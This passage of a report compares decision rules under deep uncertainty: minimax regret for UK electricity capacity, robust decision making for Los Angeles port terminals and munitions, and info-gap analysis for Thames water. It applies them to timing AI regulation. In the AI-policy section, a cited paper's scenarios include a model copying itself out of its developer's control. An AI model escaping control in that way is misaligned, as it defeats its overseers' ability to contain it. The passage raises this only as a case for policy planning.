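Zachary proved that when costs follow curves like these, two extreme futures determine the recommendation. In the 2015 analysis, they were a low-demand variation on one scenario and a cold-winter variation on another. The other 17 futures, including every main scenario, could have changed considerably without altering the recommendation, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

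In the illustrative figures, adding ten more futures between 40 and 46 GW does not change the recommendation. Adding one future that needs 48 GW raises it from 43.9 to 45.5 GW, at a cost of £78 million a year, however unlikely that future is. Adding one that needs 38 GW lowers it by only 0.4 GW. Someone who wants a larger margin therefore only has to argue that one more alarming case is possible. An AI regulator who used the rule would face the same pressure when choosing the earliest arrival date to include.

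The operator has a reason to want a larger margin because it would share the blame for a blackout but does not pay for excess capacity. The panel has seen no evidence that the operator has substantially exploited this, but in 2017 the panel warned of the "temptation to include as wide a range as conceivable".

The choice of range also implies a judgement about probabilities, which nobody at National Grid had to defend. Zachary found that a planner who gave the low-demand case a 68% chance and the cold-winter case a 32% chance, and ruled out everything else, would also have bought 47.8 GW by minimising expected cost.

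The operator now represents much of the uncertainty about demand and undelivered capacity with probability distributions, so fewer separate cases remain in the regret calculation. In 2025 and 2026 the calculation for the one-year-ahead auction produced less security than ministers had been accepting, and the operator added a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW. At £49 per kilowatt this costs about £20 million a year. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) supports the addition but calls it ad hoc. The panel wants the government to review the reliability standard and both prices, and to formalise such premiums as the method becomes fully probabilistic. In practice, officials already had a preferred level of security, and they adjusted the result when the rule stopped producing it.

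### An option that nobody would choose

Regret depends on the best available option in each future, so adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes a new undersea cable in the example of small, medium and large purchases. It would cost £300 million if demand is low, but only £100 million if demand is high, because it would earn money from trade. The costs of the other three options stay the same:

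| Option | Regret if demand is low | Regret if demand is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Medium | 60 | 160 | 160 |
| Large | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Cable | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The planner rejects the cable but now prefers the large amount to the medium one. This is hard to defend, since neither amount has changed. A company that sells large power stations could propose the cable just to get this result. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable decoy can make any option win if it is strictly cheapest in at least one future.

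They also show how the problem affects choices between projects. In one example with three projects, X, Y and Z, the rule selects only Y, but if Z is withdrawn, it selects both X and Y. In another, a planner using the rule approves two identical projects when judging them separately, but only one when judging them together. National Grid has used the rule to decide which reinforcements of the electricity network to start each year, so such cases could arise in practice.

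Decoys are less of a risk in the capacity auctions, because the options are different amounts of capacity and a decoy is hard to invent. Where companies propose the options, Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, so that a single extreme proposal has less influence.

A further objection is that the rule can recommend a compromise that no probabilities would support. Anderson and Zachary give an example with costs that are equivalent to these:

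| Option | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The best cost in every future is zero, so the regrets are the same as the costs, and X has the smallest maximum. A planner who tossed a coin between Y and Z would have average costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than the cost of X in every future. X is worth choosing only for someone who cares a great deal about avoiding a loss of 5. The electricity calculation cannot select an option like X, because the amount it chooses always has the lowest expected cost under some set of probabilities.

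### The case for the rule

The rule's defenders reply that a fully probabilistic method has similar faults. In 2017 the panel accepted that analysts using such a method would have to give a probability to every combination of circumstances, that outsiders would find the result harder to follow, and that the probabilities would still be somebody's judgement. The Panel of Technical Experts (2015) had called least worst regret the best way to reflect a cautious attitude to risk. Anderson and Zachary add that public officials who hand out valuable contracts benefit from a clear procedure that protects them from suspicion of favouritism.

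In the 2015 case the choice of method also made little difference. Zachary gave equal probabilities to the five main scenarios and got 47.7 GW. Equal probabilities for all 19 cases gave 48.0 GW. The answers were close because the cases were spread fairly evenly between the extremes. They would have been much further apart if one extreme had been remote and the other cases clustered.

The dependence on added options is also less irrational than it looks. The economist Jörg Stoye has shown that eight reasonable-sounding conditions on a decision rule together imply minimax regret. The conditions still limit the effect of new options. For example, if a new option would not be better than the best existing one in any future, adding it cannot change the choice. Someone who accepts the conditions thinks a decision should be judged partly by what the planner could have had.

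The economist Charles Manski has defended minimax regret for cases where the evidence does not support credible probabilities. He criticises "incredible certitude", the habit of giving policymakers precise predictions based on assumptions nobody can justify. He thinks planners should use probabilities when they can defend them. Otherwise, he regards minimax regret as a reasonable choice, though not the only one, because it accounts for both kinds of mistake without requiring planners to invent probabilities.

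His work on medical treatment shows another advantage, which is that the rule often favours spreading the risk. Suppose a new drug might save 30 more lives per thousand patients than the old one, or 10 fewer, and nobody can say which is likelier. Giving it to everyone risks a regret of 10 lives per thousand, and giving it to nobody risks a regret of 30. If three-quarters of patients get the new drug, the regret is 7.5 either way:

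- If the new drug is better, the quarter who did not get it lose 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 lives per thousand.
- If it is worse, the three-quarters who did get it lose 0.75 × 10 = 7.5.

Doctors can then compare the two groups and move everyone to the better drug. A planner who minimised expected deaths would normally give every patient the same drug and learn less.

Manski's argument is a better answer to the complaint that the rule ignores probabilities than to the complaint about the range. In the drug example, somebody still has to justify the 30 and the 10. Manski wants analysts to derive such limits from data and assumptions they are willing to defend. Electricity planners can do much of this with records of past winters and demand. For the rest, Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners state only that each extreme case is less likely than the main scenario it modifies. This is a much weaker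 claim than a full set of probabilities, but it stops a remote case from deciding the answer by itself.

### Regret when planners can learn

The basic rule treats a decision as final. Van der Pol, Gabbert and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *A minimax regret analysis of flood risk management strategies*. In their simplified model, planners choose the height of a dike and how much to build on the land behind it, and can revise their plans when they learn more about the climate. The adaptive plans were more robust than those from the one-off calculation, and the prospect of learning changed what was best to build today.

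An invented example shows why. A low dike costs €10 million and a high one €30 million. If the sea rises fast, the low dike leads to €60 million of flood damage. If the planner can choose only once, the largest regret is €40 million for the low dike and €20 million for the high one, so the planner builds high. Now suppose the planner can build low and raise the dike later for €28 million if the sea turns out to rise fast. That plan costs €38 million in the fast case, €8 million more than building high at the start. Its regret in the slow case is zero, so its largest regret is €8 million. The planner should now build low, provided measurements give enough warning to raise the dike in time.

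## Robust decision making at the Port of Los Angeles and in munitions planning

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed robust decision making (RDM). Like minimax regret, it starts from a wide range of futures without assuming how likely each one is. But RDM uses all of those futures, not just the extremes, and analysts consider probabilities only at the end, once they know which futures would change the decision.

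The method has five steps:

1. List the options, including doing nothing.
2. Build a model that calculates how each option turns out, and run it through hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is a different combination of uncertain inputs, such as how fast the sea rises and how long a building lasts.
3. Mark the futures in which an option fails, for example because it costs more than an alternative. A clustering program then looks for a short description that fits most of the failures and little else. Analysts call this step scenario discovery.
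4. Add or change options to deal with the failures, and run the model again.
5. Calculate how probable the failing futures would have to be to change the choice. This is the threshold probability, and the last job is to judge whether the real probability is above or below it.

If the threshold is 7%, experts who put the probability at 1% and 5% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both estimates lead to the same decision. The disagreement affects the decision only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, such as 5% and 10%.

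### Whether to raise the terminals in Los Angeles

The Port of Los Angeles, one of the largest container ports in the world, has twenty terminals where ships dock and unload. The top of a terminal stands about 3.7 metres above average sea level, and the high-voltage cables underneath are at 2.8 metres. In about a century of records, the water has never risen more than about 1.5 metres above its average. Hardening a terminal means raising it or moving its cables so that the sea cannot plausibly reach them. This costs far less during a major upgrade than at any other time, so the port had to decide whether to pay for it at the next upgrade.

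At the time, California told its agencies to consider a rise of 55 inches (1.4 metres) by 2100. With that rise, a repeat of the record high water would reach 2.9 metres and just wet the cables. A planner using only that figure would learn that a flood was possible, but not whether preventing it was worth the money.

Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012), in *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*, compared the costs instead. They assumed that if the port did not harden a terminal and floods became too frequent, it would have to rebuild early and would lose the value left in the old structure. For a terminal meant to last L years that the port has to rebuild after τ years, the loss in today's money, as a share of the upgrade cost, is

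(L − τ)/L × exp(−dτ)

where d is the discount rate, which they set at 5%. Suppose a terminal should last 75 years and floods force the port to rebuild it after 50. A third of its value is lost, but discounting over 50 years shrinks that loss to 2.7% of the upgrade cost. Hardening would be worthwhile if it cost 1% of the upgrade and a waste of money if it cost 25%. At 25%, it would pay only if floods forced the port to rebuild within about 21 years.

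The model has fourteen inputs. The researchers treated four as known, including the height of the terminal and the year of the upgrade, which they set at 2020. Three others describe the steady part of sea-level rise, and two centuries of measurements gave them a probability distribution for those. They thought that nobody could give reliable probabilities for the rest, so they used ranges:

- the extra rise if ice sheets start to collapse quickly: 0 to 30 millimetres a year
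- the year in which that starts: 2010 to 2100
- the spread of hourly water levels around the yearly average, which storms affect: between today's level and 10% more
- the time the terminal stays in use: 30 to 100 years
- the yearly chance of flooding that would make the port rebuild: 5% to 50%

They then drew 500 combinations, spread evenly across these ranges, and calculated the average saving from hardening in each.

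### From 500 futures to one probability

The first run tested hardening the underside of the terminals, where the cables are, at an assumed 1% of the upgrade cost. Hardening paid for itself in 173 of the 500 futures. This 35% share is not the probability that hardening would pay for itself, because the sample was designed to cover the ranges and gave unlikely futures as much weight as likely ones.

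The clustering program found that hardening usually paid when the terminal stayed in use for more than 50 years, the spread of hourly water levels grew by more than 3%, and the ice started collapsing early and fast. The collapse had to add 14 millimetres a year to sea level if it began in 2010, and 0.3 millimetres more for each year of delay, so one that began in 2040 had to add 23 millimetres a year. Together with the steady rise, this would raise the sea about two metres by 2100.

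Of the 500 futures, 113 met all three conditions, and hardening paid off in 109 of them. The description is therefore precise but incomplete, since it leaves out 64 of the 173 futures in which hardening paid off. The amount of flooding the port would tolerate made little difference, so its staff did not have to settle on a figure without any experience to base it on.

Let P be the probability that all three conditions hold. Hardening breaks even on average when

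P × (average saving if they hold) = (1 − P) × (average loss if they don't)

which gives

P = loss ÷ (loss + saving)

This has the same form as the Dutch-style formula for dates, a/(a + b). For the terminal's underside, the answer was about 7%, so the average saving must have been about 13 times the average loss.

The researchers then looked at the evidence for each condition. They fitted distributions to two published assessments of sea-level rise, after widening both to allow for local differences. The chance of a fast enough collapse was 14% under one and 16% under the other. For all three conditions to have a 7% chance of being met, the other two would need a joint probability of 44 to 50%, or about 67% each.

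Neither condition is likely. The port built its first container terminals in the 1960s and overhauled them in the 1980s, when ships grew, so a terminal life of more than 50 years would be unprecedented there. Model projections for the coast near San Francisco show the spread of water levels growing by at most 3%. Even if the true limit is 5%, and every value up to it is equally likely, the chance of exceeding 3% is about 38%. Multiplying that by 16% gives 6%, which is below the threshold even if the terminal is certain to last more than 50 years.

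Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), who reworked this part of the study in a journal article with the same title, add that 7% is a lower bound on the threshold. The calculation gave futures with very large savings the same weight as those in which hardening barely paid for itself. If the very large savings are less likely than that, the threshold is higher and the case for hardening is weaker still.

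### Four facilities and one candidate

The 2012 study repeated the analysis for the top of the terminals, for a lower set of berths, and for a road crossing that is lower again. The researchers had to choose a hardening cost for each facility that was low enough to make the question interesting:

| Facility | Height above average sea level | Assumed cost (share of upgrade) | Life needed | Growth in spread of water levels needed | Threshold probability | Chance of fast enough ice loss |
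|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal top | 3.70 m | 0.1% | Over 75 years | Over 5% | 11% | 14–16% |
| Terminal underside | 2.80 m | 1% | Over 50 years | Over 3% | 7% | 14–16% |
| Berths 206–209 | 2.32 m | 5% | Over 50 years | Over 0.6% | 10% | 13–16% |
| Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing | 1.87 m | 25% | Over 30 years | Over 2% | 14% | 34–35% |

The port estimated that hardening would cost about 25% as much as the upgrade at every facility. Hardening the three facilities other than the crossing would be worth considering only if it were 5, 25 or 250 times cheaper, depending on the facility. The conclusion was that only the crossing merited serious consideration.

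That is rightly weaker than a recommendation to build. Every future in the sample has a life of at least 30 years, so the crossing's case depends on ice and storms. If the spread of water levels is equally likely to grow by any amount up to 3%, the chance that it grows enough is about 38%, and the probability of both conditions is 13%, just below the 14% threshold. If the limit is 5%, the probability of both is about 21%, well above the threshold. The port could learn more from a better study of local storms than from another projection of global sea level.

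### A threshold instead of a percentile

California's 2018 guidance gave a sea-level rise of 2.1 metres at San Francisco a 1-in-200 chance under high emissions. The port study's two projections put the chance of an ice collapse that would produce about the same rise around thirty times higher. A port that designed for a fixed percentile, say the 95th, would have to decide which of these forecasts to believe, because two metres is beyond the 95th percentile of one and well short of it in the other. Both forecasts lead to leaving the cables where they are, because the threshold is 7% and two other unlikely conditions would also have to be met. The choice of forecast does matter for the crossing, because anyone who gives fast enough ice loss less than a 14% chance would leave the crossing alone, regardless of what they expect from storms.

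The researchers also ran an ordinary probabilistic analysis of the terminal's underside, giving the two assessments equal weight, and reached the same decision. Hardening had only a 16% chance of paying for itself even if the terminal lasted 100 years, and less than a 1% chance if it lasted less than about 50 years. The simpler method is enough when the evidence is this one-sided, and Sriver and colleagues accept that it is more streamlined when decision makers trust the probabilities.

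They argue for the longer method because a single distribution hides which numbers are well supported. The chance that hardening is worth its cost depends mostly on ice collapse and storms, which scientists understand least, and hardly at all on the steady rise in sea level, which they understand fairly well. A probabilistic analysis averages all of these together, while RDM keeps them separate until the last step, so a port official can see that the case for hardening depends on a guess about storms. Treating an input as deeply uncertain when good probabilities exist wastes some computing time. Relying on poor probabilities for a deeply uncertain input is worse, because the plan may then fail in a future that nobody tested.

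### Weapons for a series of wars

Military planners face the same difficulty when buying weapons, with less data. Loeb (2005), a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, described how the United States then decided how many precision-guided weapons to buy. Planners predicted demand from a few specific war scenarios and did not make cost an integral part of the calculation, so they could not easily see what they would give up by choosing a cheaper or more varied stock. Testing stocks against a wide range of wars produced more flexible portfolios.

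Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, extended this approach to air-launched weapons. Each strategy they compared combined a target stock of different weapon types with rules for buying replacements. They used a fast model to assign weapons to targets in each campaign, and built a generator around it that produced many thousands of possible twenty-year series of campaigns. They then ran the strategies through these series to see which performed well across a wide range of threats and budgets.

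One strategy proved robust over a wide range of futures, and its success depended on the rules for refilling the stock after each campaign as well as on the mix of weapons. Suppose two air forces each own 1,000 long-range missiles and use 600 in a war. Five years later, a second war requires 900. The first air force started ordering 100 a year right after the first war and has 900 ready. The second spent three years reviewing its needs before ordering at the same rate, and has 600. A plan for a single war would not show this difference, because it ends before either air force has to reorder.

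The same applies to an AI testing laboratory. A regulator could spend months deciding how many staff the laboratory should open with and still fail because it had no rule for expanding the laboratory when models improved. It could base such a rule on triggers like those in the Thames plan.

The munitions study was a proof of concept and does not show that the Pentagon would have fought better with the robust mix. The port study is easier to check because its model is a short formula that anyone can recalculate. A simulated war contains far more assumptions about how weapons perform and how an enemy behaves, and running it thousands of times does not correct an assumption shared by every run.

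### What the method leaves to judgement

RDM still requires someone to choose the ranges from which futures are sampled. In the port study, the threshold came from averages over the sampled futures, so wider ranges would have changed it. If more extreme storms had doubled the average saving inside the failing group, the threshold would have fallen from 7% to about 4%. Minimax regret has a more severe version of this problem, because a single extra future can change its answer, while one more extreme case among 500 barely changes an average in RDM.

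The description of the futures in which a plan fails can also be poor. For the top of the terminals, it covered only 40% of the futures in which hardening was worth its cost, so a planner who watched for the described conditions would miss most of those futures. In about a third of the futures it did cover, hardening was not worth its cost.

A subtler weakness is that the study multiplied the probabilities of the three conditions, which is correct only if they are independent. A warmer climate could plausibly bring both faster ice loss and stronger storms. American missile planners in the 1960s met the same problem when they added up worst cases. In the extreme case where stronger storms always came with fast ice loss, the chance of both would be 14 to 16%. Hardening the cables at 1% of the upgrade cost would then be worthwhile if the terminal had about an even chance of lasting 50 years.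 Dependence between the conditions doesn't justify hardening the terminals, which the port expected to cost 25%, but it makes the study's 7% test less reliable than it looks.

RDM is also limited to the options that people think of. The port study tested only full hardening or none, and assumed that the port would respond to frequent floods only with a complete rebuild. It did not test moving just the cables, or designing the terminal so that engineers could raise it later. Much of the method's value comes from adding options and running the model again, which the study did not do. Sriver and colleagues suggest that cheap early measures and better monitoring could make the decision more robust.

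The port's 500 runs took a few minutes on a laptop, but a large simulation could take far longer. Robust decision making also requires people to make judgements at more stages than a probabilistic analysis does. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) recommended the method to the US Air Force for choosing future forces. It also listed possible obstacles: whether suitable models exist, how realistic they are, and whether the service has enough people with the skills to use them.

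Finally, with a threshold in hand, someone must still judge whether the probability is above or below 7%, and in the port's case the evidence on storms was a handful of studies that disagreed. This judgement is easier than choosing a full distribution because it is a yes-or-no question about a specific set of events, but that advantage disappears when the best estimate is close to the threshold, as at the crossing.

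### Stress tests for AI policy

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making (RDM) for AI policy. Mengesha argues that policies that depend on an accurate forecast fail either because the parties never agree on the forecast and nothing happens, or because they agree on one and events turn out differently.

The paper mainly criticizes the safety policies of AI companies. Each company follows its own triggers for tightening safeguards and sorts dangers into separate categories. Mengesha gives examples of dangers that fall between these categories, including a cyberattack that disables safety controls in a biology laboratory and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. In such a crisis, companies and governments would be discussing their responses together for the first time.

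The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

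Part of the case for publishing plans comes from experiments on climate cooperation. When players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, their joint investment collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Each expected the others to hold back. Published plans could help by showing each party what the others intend, though outsiders could not check every filing because some would be restricted.

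The registry is a proposal, and the paper does not test any policy against simulated futures. The registry uses only part of RDM. A panel can write a few dozen scenarios, limited to what its members can imagine, whereas RDM generates hundreds of combinations mechanically and then identifies the dangerous ones. The registry also has no equivalent of the threshold probability, so it could show that nobody has a plan for an escaped model but not how much to spend on one. The ratings of emergency powers by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues are closer to a test, but they rest on judgement.

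Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models will exceed Europe's computing threshold may be the closest thing to an RDM analysis of AI. Their 1,000 runs, under both a fixed threshold and a moving one, provide most of what RDM needs, although they used them to produce percentiles. To turn the forecast into a stress test, the AI Office would first have to define failure, for example as having fewer than one safety specialist per model. A staff of 100 specialists would fail by the end of 2028 in more than 95% of the runs, since the 5th percentile is 103 models. A staff of 200 would fail in roughly 30%, judging by the published percentiles. The office could then use scenario discovery to find what the failing runs have in common, such as faster growth in computing power or companies splitting it among more models, and consider how likely those conditions are.

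Extending this approach to the dangers of AI is harder. The port could calculate the cost of a flood from terminal height and sea level. No comparable formula gives the harm from releasing a dangerous model a year before anyone can test it, so analysts would have to treat that harm as another deeply uncertain input and justify the range they chose.

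## Info-gap analysis of water supply in the Thames basin

Robust decision making requires analysts to choose and defend a range for every deeply uncertain input. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis for cases where nobody can say how wide the range should be. The planner asks how wrong a best estimate could be before each plan stops meeting a set requirement.

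### How wrong the estimate can be

Ben-Haim (2024), in *Evidence and uncertainty*, describes the uncertainty as a family of ranges around the best estimate. The smallest range contains only the estimate itself. Each larger one contains all the smaller ones, and usually there is no largest. The planner doesn't say how likely any value inside a range is. An option's robustness is the size of the widest range within which it meets the requirement at every point, so only the worst point in each range matters:

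robustness = the largest h for which (worst result within range h) ≥ requirement

Here is an invented example. A water company serving London can build a reservoir or a desalination plant, and it judges each by the surplus of water in a dry year, in millions of litres a day. If rivers flow as the company expects, the surplus will be 200 with the reservoir and 120 with the desalination plant. The reservoir fills from the river, so every percentage point by which flows fall short of the estimate costs 8 million litres. With the desalination plant it costs only 4 million, because the plant uses seawater and only the city's existing supplies suffer. For a required surplus r, the reservoir's robustness is (200 − r)/8 and the desalination plant's is (120 − r)/4:

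| Required surplus | Shortfall in flow the reservoir tolerates | Shortfall in flow the desalination plant tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 30% |
| 40 | 20% | 20% |
| 80 | 15% | 10% |
| 120 | 10% | 0% |
| 160 | 5% | Misses the requirement even if the estimate is right |

Plotting each column of percentages against the requirement gives a robustness curve. The curves slope downwards because a more demanding requirement leaves less room for error, and each reaches zero where the requirement equals the result the planner predicts. A company that builds the reservoir because it expects a surplus of 200, and needs all 200, has no room for error in its estimate.

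The two curves cross at a surplus of 40 million litres. A company that only has to avoid a shortage should build the desalination plant, while one that wants a surplus of 80 million litres should build the reservoir. Ben-Haim calls this a preference reversal.

Robustness curves can also cross at a level nobody would set as a requirement. Ben-Haim's illustration divides a budget among five uses in two ways, with predicted benefits of 35 and 55. By his formula, the curves cross at a benefit of about 0.2, so the division with the higher prediction is also more robust for practically any requirement a planner would set.

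The company can't use the method to determine whether a 25% tolerance is enough. Ben-Haim suggests comparing the decision with similar ones and considering how bad a failure would be. The company could also look at past errors. A 25% tolerance is reassuring if river flow forecasts have usually missed by 10%, but not if they have usually missed by 40%.

### Good surprises

Info-gap analysis also has a measure for good luck, which Ben-Haim calls opportuneness. It is the smallest error in the estimate that would make an exceptionally good result possible, so a lower figure is better. Suppose the company could stop pumping from an overused chalk stream if it had a surplus of 240. The reservoir would provide that surplus if flows were 5% higher than expected, while the desalination plant would need flows 30% higher.

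Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, suggests choosing between about equally robust options by their opportuneness, or potential for a good surprise. At a required surplus of 40, both options tolerate a 20% shortfall, so the company would build the reservoir, which is more opportune. He also points out that giving up a little robustness can sometimes make a good surprise much more likely.

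### Was bin Laden at Abbottabad?

Ben-Haim has also applied the method to military intelligence. In lecture notes, Ben-Haim (2020) analyzes whether Osama bin Laden was at Abbottabad, the Pakistani town where American forces killed him in 2011, first using subjective probability and then info-gap robustness.

An example with invented numbers shows how such an analysis can work. Suppose analysts' best estimate is a 60% chance that he is there. The president thinks a helicopter raid is justified if the chance is at least 40%, and a bombing, which might leave no proof of who died, if it is at least 55%. The raid would still be justified if the estimate were up to 20 percentage points too high, and the bombing if it were up to 5 points too high. If some analysts say 45% and others 80%, the president can approve the raid without settling their disagreement, but not the bombing.

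The 40% serves the same purpose as the threshold probability in the port study, but info-gap analysis measures how far the best estimate is from the 40%.

### Two methods, one water system

Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013), in *Robust Decision Making and Info-Gap Decision Theory for Water Resource System Planning*, applied both methods to the expansion of London's water supply. They compared 20 portfolios of new infrastructure and treated river flows, water demand and energy prices as severely uncertain. They simulated each portfolio with a computer model of the Thames basin's water system and judged it on several measures, including supply reliability, how far storage ran down, capital and operating costs, energy use, and the flow left in the rivers.

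Info-gap analysis and RDM at first led to different recommendations. Info-gap analysis used each portfolio's worst and best results as the ranges widened, while RDM used its results across a sample of bad, ordinary and good futures. A portfolio that does badly under one set of conditions close to the best estimate will look poor in an info-gap analysis, even if it does well nearly everywhere else.

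Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company compares the reservoir with a water-recycling plant and only needs to avoid failure. The reservoir fails whenever flows are more than 25% below the estimate. The recycling plant fails only if flows are more than 20% below their estimate and energy prices are also more than 20% above theirs, because it would then have to run constantly on power the company can't afford. In an info-gap analysis that widens both ranges together, the recycling plant fails beyond 20% and the reservoir beyond 25%, so the company builds the reservoir. An RDM analyst might instead sample futures evenly from 50% below to 50% above both estimates. The reservoir would fail in 25% of them and the recycling plant in 9% (30% × 30%), so the recycling plant would look better.

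Either answer can be right, depending on how large the errors in the estimates are. If the estimates are never wrong by more than 22%, the reservoir always works and the recycling plant occasionally doesn't. If errors of 40% are common, the recycling plant is much safer. The methods give different answers because info-gap analysis gives priority to small errors, while even sampling gives large and small errors equal weight.

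Matrosov, Woods and Harou concluded that planners should use the two methods together, since each can show how the details of the other have favoured particular plans. That seems right, and it applies to other methods too. *Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty* (Matrosov, Padula and Harou, 2013) compared RDM with least-cost optimisation on the same Thames system and found that they also produced different plans. A water company that uses only one method may not realise how much that method has shaped its plan.

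### The same comparison for climate policy

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compared info-gap analysis and RDM on the larger question of how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might respond abruptly beyond some threshold. The two methods gave broadly similar advice but differed in the details.

In both info-gap analysis and robust decision making (RDM), analysts represent the future as a set of possibilities instead of a single probability distribution, look for options that meet a requirement in many of them, and present trade-offs instead of one ranking. But analysts start with a best estimate in info-gap analysis and leave probabilities until last in RDM. The methods also differ in their treatment of gains and losses and of imprecise probabilities.

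Two methods can give similar advice on climate and conflicting advice on London's water. They are likely to agree when one option is clearly better across most futures, and to disagree when several options are close or fail for different reasons. Agreement is therefore useful evidence for a plan, though it is weaker than it looks if both methods used the same model.

### Sniedovich's criticism

The most persistent critic of info-gap analysis is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) makes two objections. One is that the method isn't new. Sniedovich proved that it is a special case of a rule the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, under which a planner chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Ben-Haim had called the method "radically different from all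 current theories".

The proof treats the decision as a game. The planner chooses an option and the size of a range, and an opponent then picks the worst value inside that range. The planner's score is the size of the range if the option still meets the requirement, and zero otherwise. A planner who wants the highest guaranteed score will choose the option that info-gap analysis recommends.

Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that Wald's rule can describe any info-gap choice, but argues that people who use the two rules can still choose differently. Suppose the water company believes that flows could fall 30% short. Wald's rule, applied to the surplus, favours the desalination plant, which would just avoid a shortage at that level, while the reservoir would leave the city 40 million litres a day short. If the company needs a surplus of 80 million litres a day, info-gap analysis favours the reservoir,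 which delivers that surplus over a wider range of flows, although neither option can guarantee it at 30%. Both men are right, because Sniedovich's proof applies Wald's rule to something other than the surplus. This matters more for the method's claim to originality than for planning a reservoir.

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that info-gap analysis searches outwards from the best estimate and stops at the first failure. Under severe uncertainty, that estimate may be little better than a guess, and the truth could lie far outside the area searched. Sniedovich therefore says that the method doesn't tackle severe uncertainty and "simply takes no notice of it". In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) compares info-gap analysis to the "radius of stability", an established measure of how large a disturbance a system can withstand near one state.

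He illustrates the danger in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) with an option that fails over most of the possible range but ranks as the more robust of two. Such a case is easy to construct. Suppose one plan works only when river flows are within 10% of the estimate, and another works at every level of flow except those between 8% and 9% below the estimate. Under info-gap analysis, the first plan has a robustness of 10% and the second 8%, so the first ranks higher even though it fails at almost every level of flow.

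Another difficulty is that when several things are uncertain, someone has to decide how an error in one compares with an error in another. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich (2011) quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who thinks this choice is likely to affect the result. In the reservoir and recycling example, the ranges for river flows and energy prices widened at the same rate. If the company thought its estimate of flows was twice as uncertain as its estimate of prices, a 40% error in flows would go with a 20% error in prices. The recycling plant would then tolerate a 40% error in flows, against 25% for the reservoir, so the recommendation would reverse.

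### How far Ben-Haim's reply succeeds

Ben-Haim's main reply is that info-gap analysis is not local, because the ranges it considers grow without limit. He agrees that changing the best estimate will usually change the decision. But he argues that nobody has to believe the estimate, because the purpose of the analysis is to find out how wrong it can be. The larger the errors an option tolerates, the farther from the estimate the planner can be confident in it.

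This reply works for an option that turns out to be very robust. If the reservoir prevented shortages even when rivers carried half the expected water, it would hardly matter that the estimate was a guess. The reply is much weaker when robustness is modest and the planner uses it to rank options. The ranges may have no limit in theory, but the score depends only on the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure. Ben-Haim largely concedes Sniedovich's point for those cases when he says that low robustness justifies only local confidence.

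However, the objection matters little in some common cases. When results get steadily worse as one quantity moves in one direction, every value past the nearest failure also fails. The reservoir option leads to a shortage when flows are below 75% of the original estimate, and the desalination option does when they are below 70%. If the company lowers its estimate by 10 points, both options lose 10 points of robustness, so their order stays the same.

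With more than one uncertain quantity, the ranking of options by robustness can change. If the company lowers its estimate of flows by the same 10 points in the comparison with the recycling plant, the reservoir's robustness falls from 25% to 15%. The recycling plant's robustness stays at 20%, because energy prices still have to rise by that much before it fails, so the plant is now more robust than the reservoir.

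Ben-Haim also argues that a more robust option is often more likely to succeed. He has proved that, under certain conditions, any change to a plan that raises its robustness also raises its chance of success, even if nobody knows what that chance is. These conditions don't always hold. In the recycling example, if errors of up to 50% were equally likely, the less robust option would succeed 91% of the time and the more robust one 75%. He adds that animals searching for food and investors in financial markets seem to use robust strategies, and that competition would have eliminated those strategies if they had a poor chance of success. But a city builds a reservoir once, so it can't correct a poor estimate many times as foragers and investors can.

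The dispute continued after both exchanges, and Sniedovich (2022) was still raising the same objections sixteen years after first making them. The practical answer for a planner is to repeat the analysis from several starting points and see whether the preferred option changes. A regulator who starts from Forecaster A's arrival date learns how much error in that date a plan can tolerate, and should then repeat the analysis from Forecaster B's date.

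## One AI decision under each of the four rules

The four rules can recommend different dates even when a regulator applies them to the same forecast and the same costs. Suppose a government wants a laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and an emergency team with the legal power to halt a model. The nearest real proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which would require AI companies to keep safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also give officials "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

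The numbers in this example are invented. Keeping the finished regime ready for a year with nothing to do counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each year in which dangerous models exist without the regime counts as a loss of 9 units. The 10th percentile of the arrival date is one year away, the median three years and the 90th percentile 23 years. This forecast is very lopsided, but Lifland and colleagues published a similar one in August. Halstead's corresponding percentiles for the Automated Coder are now about one month, two years and 23 years away.

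Assume for now that the government can have the regime ready on any date it likes.

### A date from each rule

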